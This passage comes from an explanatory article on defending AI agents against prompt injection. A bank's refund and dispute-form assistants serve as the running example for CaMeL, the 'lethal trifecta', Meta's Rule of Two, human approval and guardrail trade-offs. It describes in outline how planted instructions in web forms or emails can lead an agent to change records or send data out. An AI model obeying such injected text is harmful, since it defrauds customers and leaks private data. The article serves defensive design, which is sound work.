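Suppose the staff member instead asks the assistant to update every customer's contact details from the forms. The plan now includes a legitimate step that changes email addresses, and the fraudster supplies one of the new addresses. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the interpreter records that the address came from a web form, so a policy can block the change until somebody has verified it.

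CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a customer who lies to the bank's chat assistant. It also enforces only the policies that developers write. It applies each policy to one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express, such as a requirement to close every ticket the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan against such rules before running it. Their check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

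### What CaMeL costs

Reports differ widely on how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminates nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The SecureClaw defence and Progent, a system of permission policies, each completed 59, although at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent.

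Part of the difference may come from the set-up. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's result before it sees that result, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of each tool's output to do reasonably well, and that the original evaluation had needed them too. Writing these descriptions is a small, one-time job for a bank with a dozen tools, but the work grows if teams keep adding tools from other companies.

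Some tasks are a poor fit no matter how good the descriptions are. If a bank employee writes "Read this email and do whatever it asks", the right steps depend on the email's untrusted text, so they can't be fully planned in advance.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. *AgentSys* (2026), which used a smaller model and counted all tokens, reports 6.09 million for CaMeL, 7.4 times the 0.82 million for an unprotected agent, and 2.60 million for Progent.

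A sandbox is simpler than CaMeL but controls less. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data came from.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simpler rule for preventing data theft. An agent is dangerous if it can access private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

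Outside communication includes email, the image trick described earlier, and links that the assistant displays for the user to click. A bank that removes the email tool but lets the chat window load outside images hasn't removed the third part.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful changes. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, it says an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The dispute-form assistant has all three because it reads the forms, opens customer records and can change an email address.

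The bank could remove the assistant's ability to change records and have staff make the changes themselves. The assistant would still save them the reading. Other products would lose most of their purpose under a similar restriction. Meta's example, an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies, needs all three properties.

The bank's refund assistant has the same problem, since it reads messages from strangers, accesses accounts and moves money. The bank can reduce the assistant's access to private data by letting it open only the logged-in customer's account. A fraudster logged in to their own account could then reach only their own data. For the refund, code that checks the customer's identity, the limit and the fee history might count as the other reliable check.

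### Human approval

Approval works best when software outside the model enforces it, as in the OpenAI process described earlier. AWS offers a similar setting for agents built on its Bedrock service. The setting gives the application the function's name and parameters to show to a person. In the dispute-form case, a staff member who had asked for a summary would see a request to change an email address and would have good reason to refuse.

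Approval has to come from the right person. Asking the customer to confirm a refund protects against the assistant's mistakes but not against fraud, because a fraudster will say yes.

If the assistant handles 2,000 refunds a day and a person takes a minute to review each one before approval, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, the work of about four full-time employees. Reviewing only refunds above $200 might cut the number to 100 a day, which takes less than two hours. Fraudsters could then keep each request below $200, so the bank would still need to limit how many refunds one customer can receive. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if nearly every request they see is legitimate.

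### Are imperfect guardrails worth having?

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up for an attacker who keeps trying.

Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they tested, but still call detectors "useful—but limited". Most people who misuse a bank's assistant won't spend hundreds of rounds on it. If 1,000 people a day paste in a jailbreak they found online, a detector that catches 95% reduces the number that get through from 1,000 to 50. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares guardrails to the firewalls that protect web applications from known attacks. Guardrails are an extra protection for an application that should also be secure without them.

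Guardrails can also make a determined attack require more effort. In the evaluation by Deep and colleagues, the strongest prompt-based defence held for 277 rounds, or about 2,770 messages. A bank that suspends an account after 20 blocked messages would interrupt such an attacker early, though an attacker with many accounts could continue. Paid testers found only a few serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that a well-funded defence of a narrow subject can hold out much longer.

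The extra protection reduces the amount of useful work completed. In *CT0* (2026), a set of tests of security models, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard allowed only 2 attacks and completed 22 tasks, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

The more serious objection is that good results on fixed tests provide "only a false sense of security", as Nasr and colleagues warn. This matters most if a team gives the assistant more power because of those results. Suppose a bank with no detector would limit refunds to $40, but raises the limit to $2,000 after buying one that catches 95% of attacks. If every missed attack obtains the maximum refund, the average loss per attempt rises from $40 to 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. Against an adaptive attacker who succeeds 83% of the time, it would be $1,660. If the bank kept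 the $40 limit, the same detector would reduce the average loss to $2 for ordinary attacks and about $33 for adaptive ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises designers to plan for failure. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can trick into using its authority on their behalf. It recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix. Its author says that no "product or appliance" can fully remove the risk, according to The Record. The NCSC's advice implies that a language model may be the wrong technology for issuing refunds if the bank couldn't tolerate the losses that remain after limiting the refund tool.
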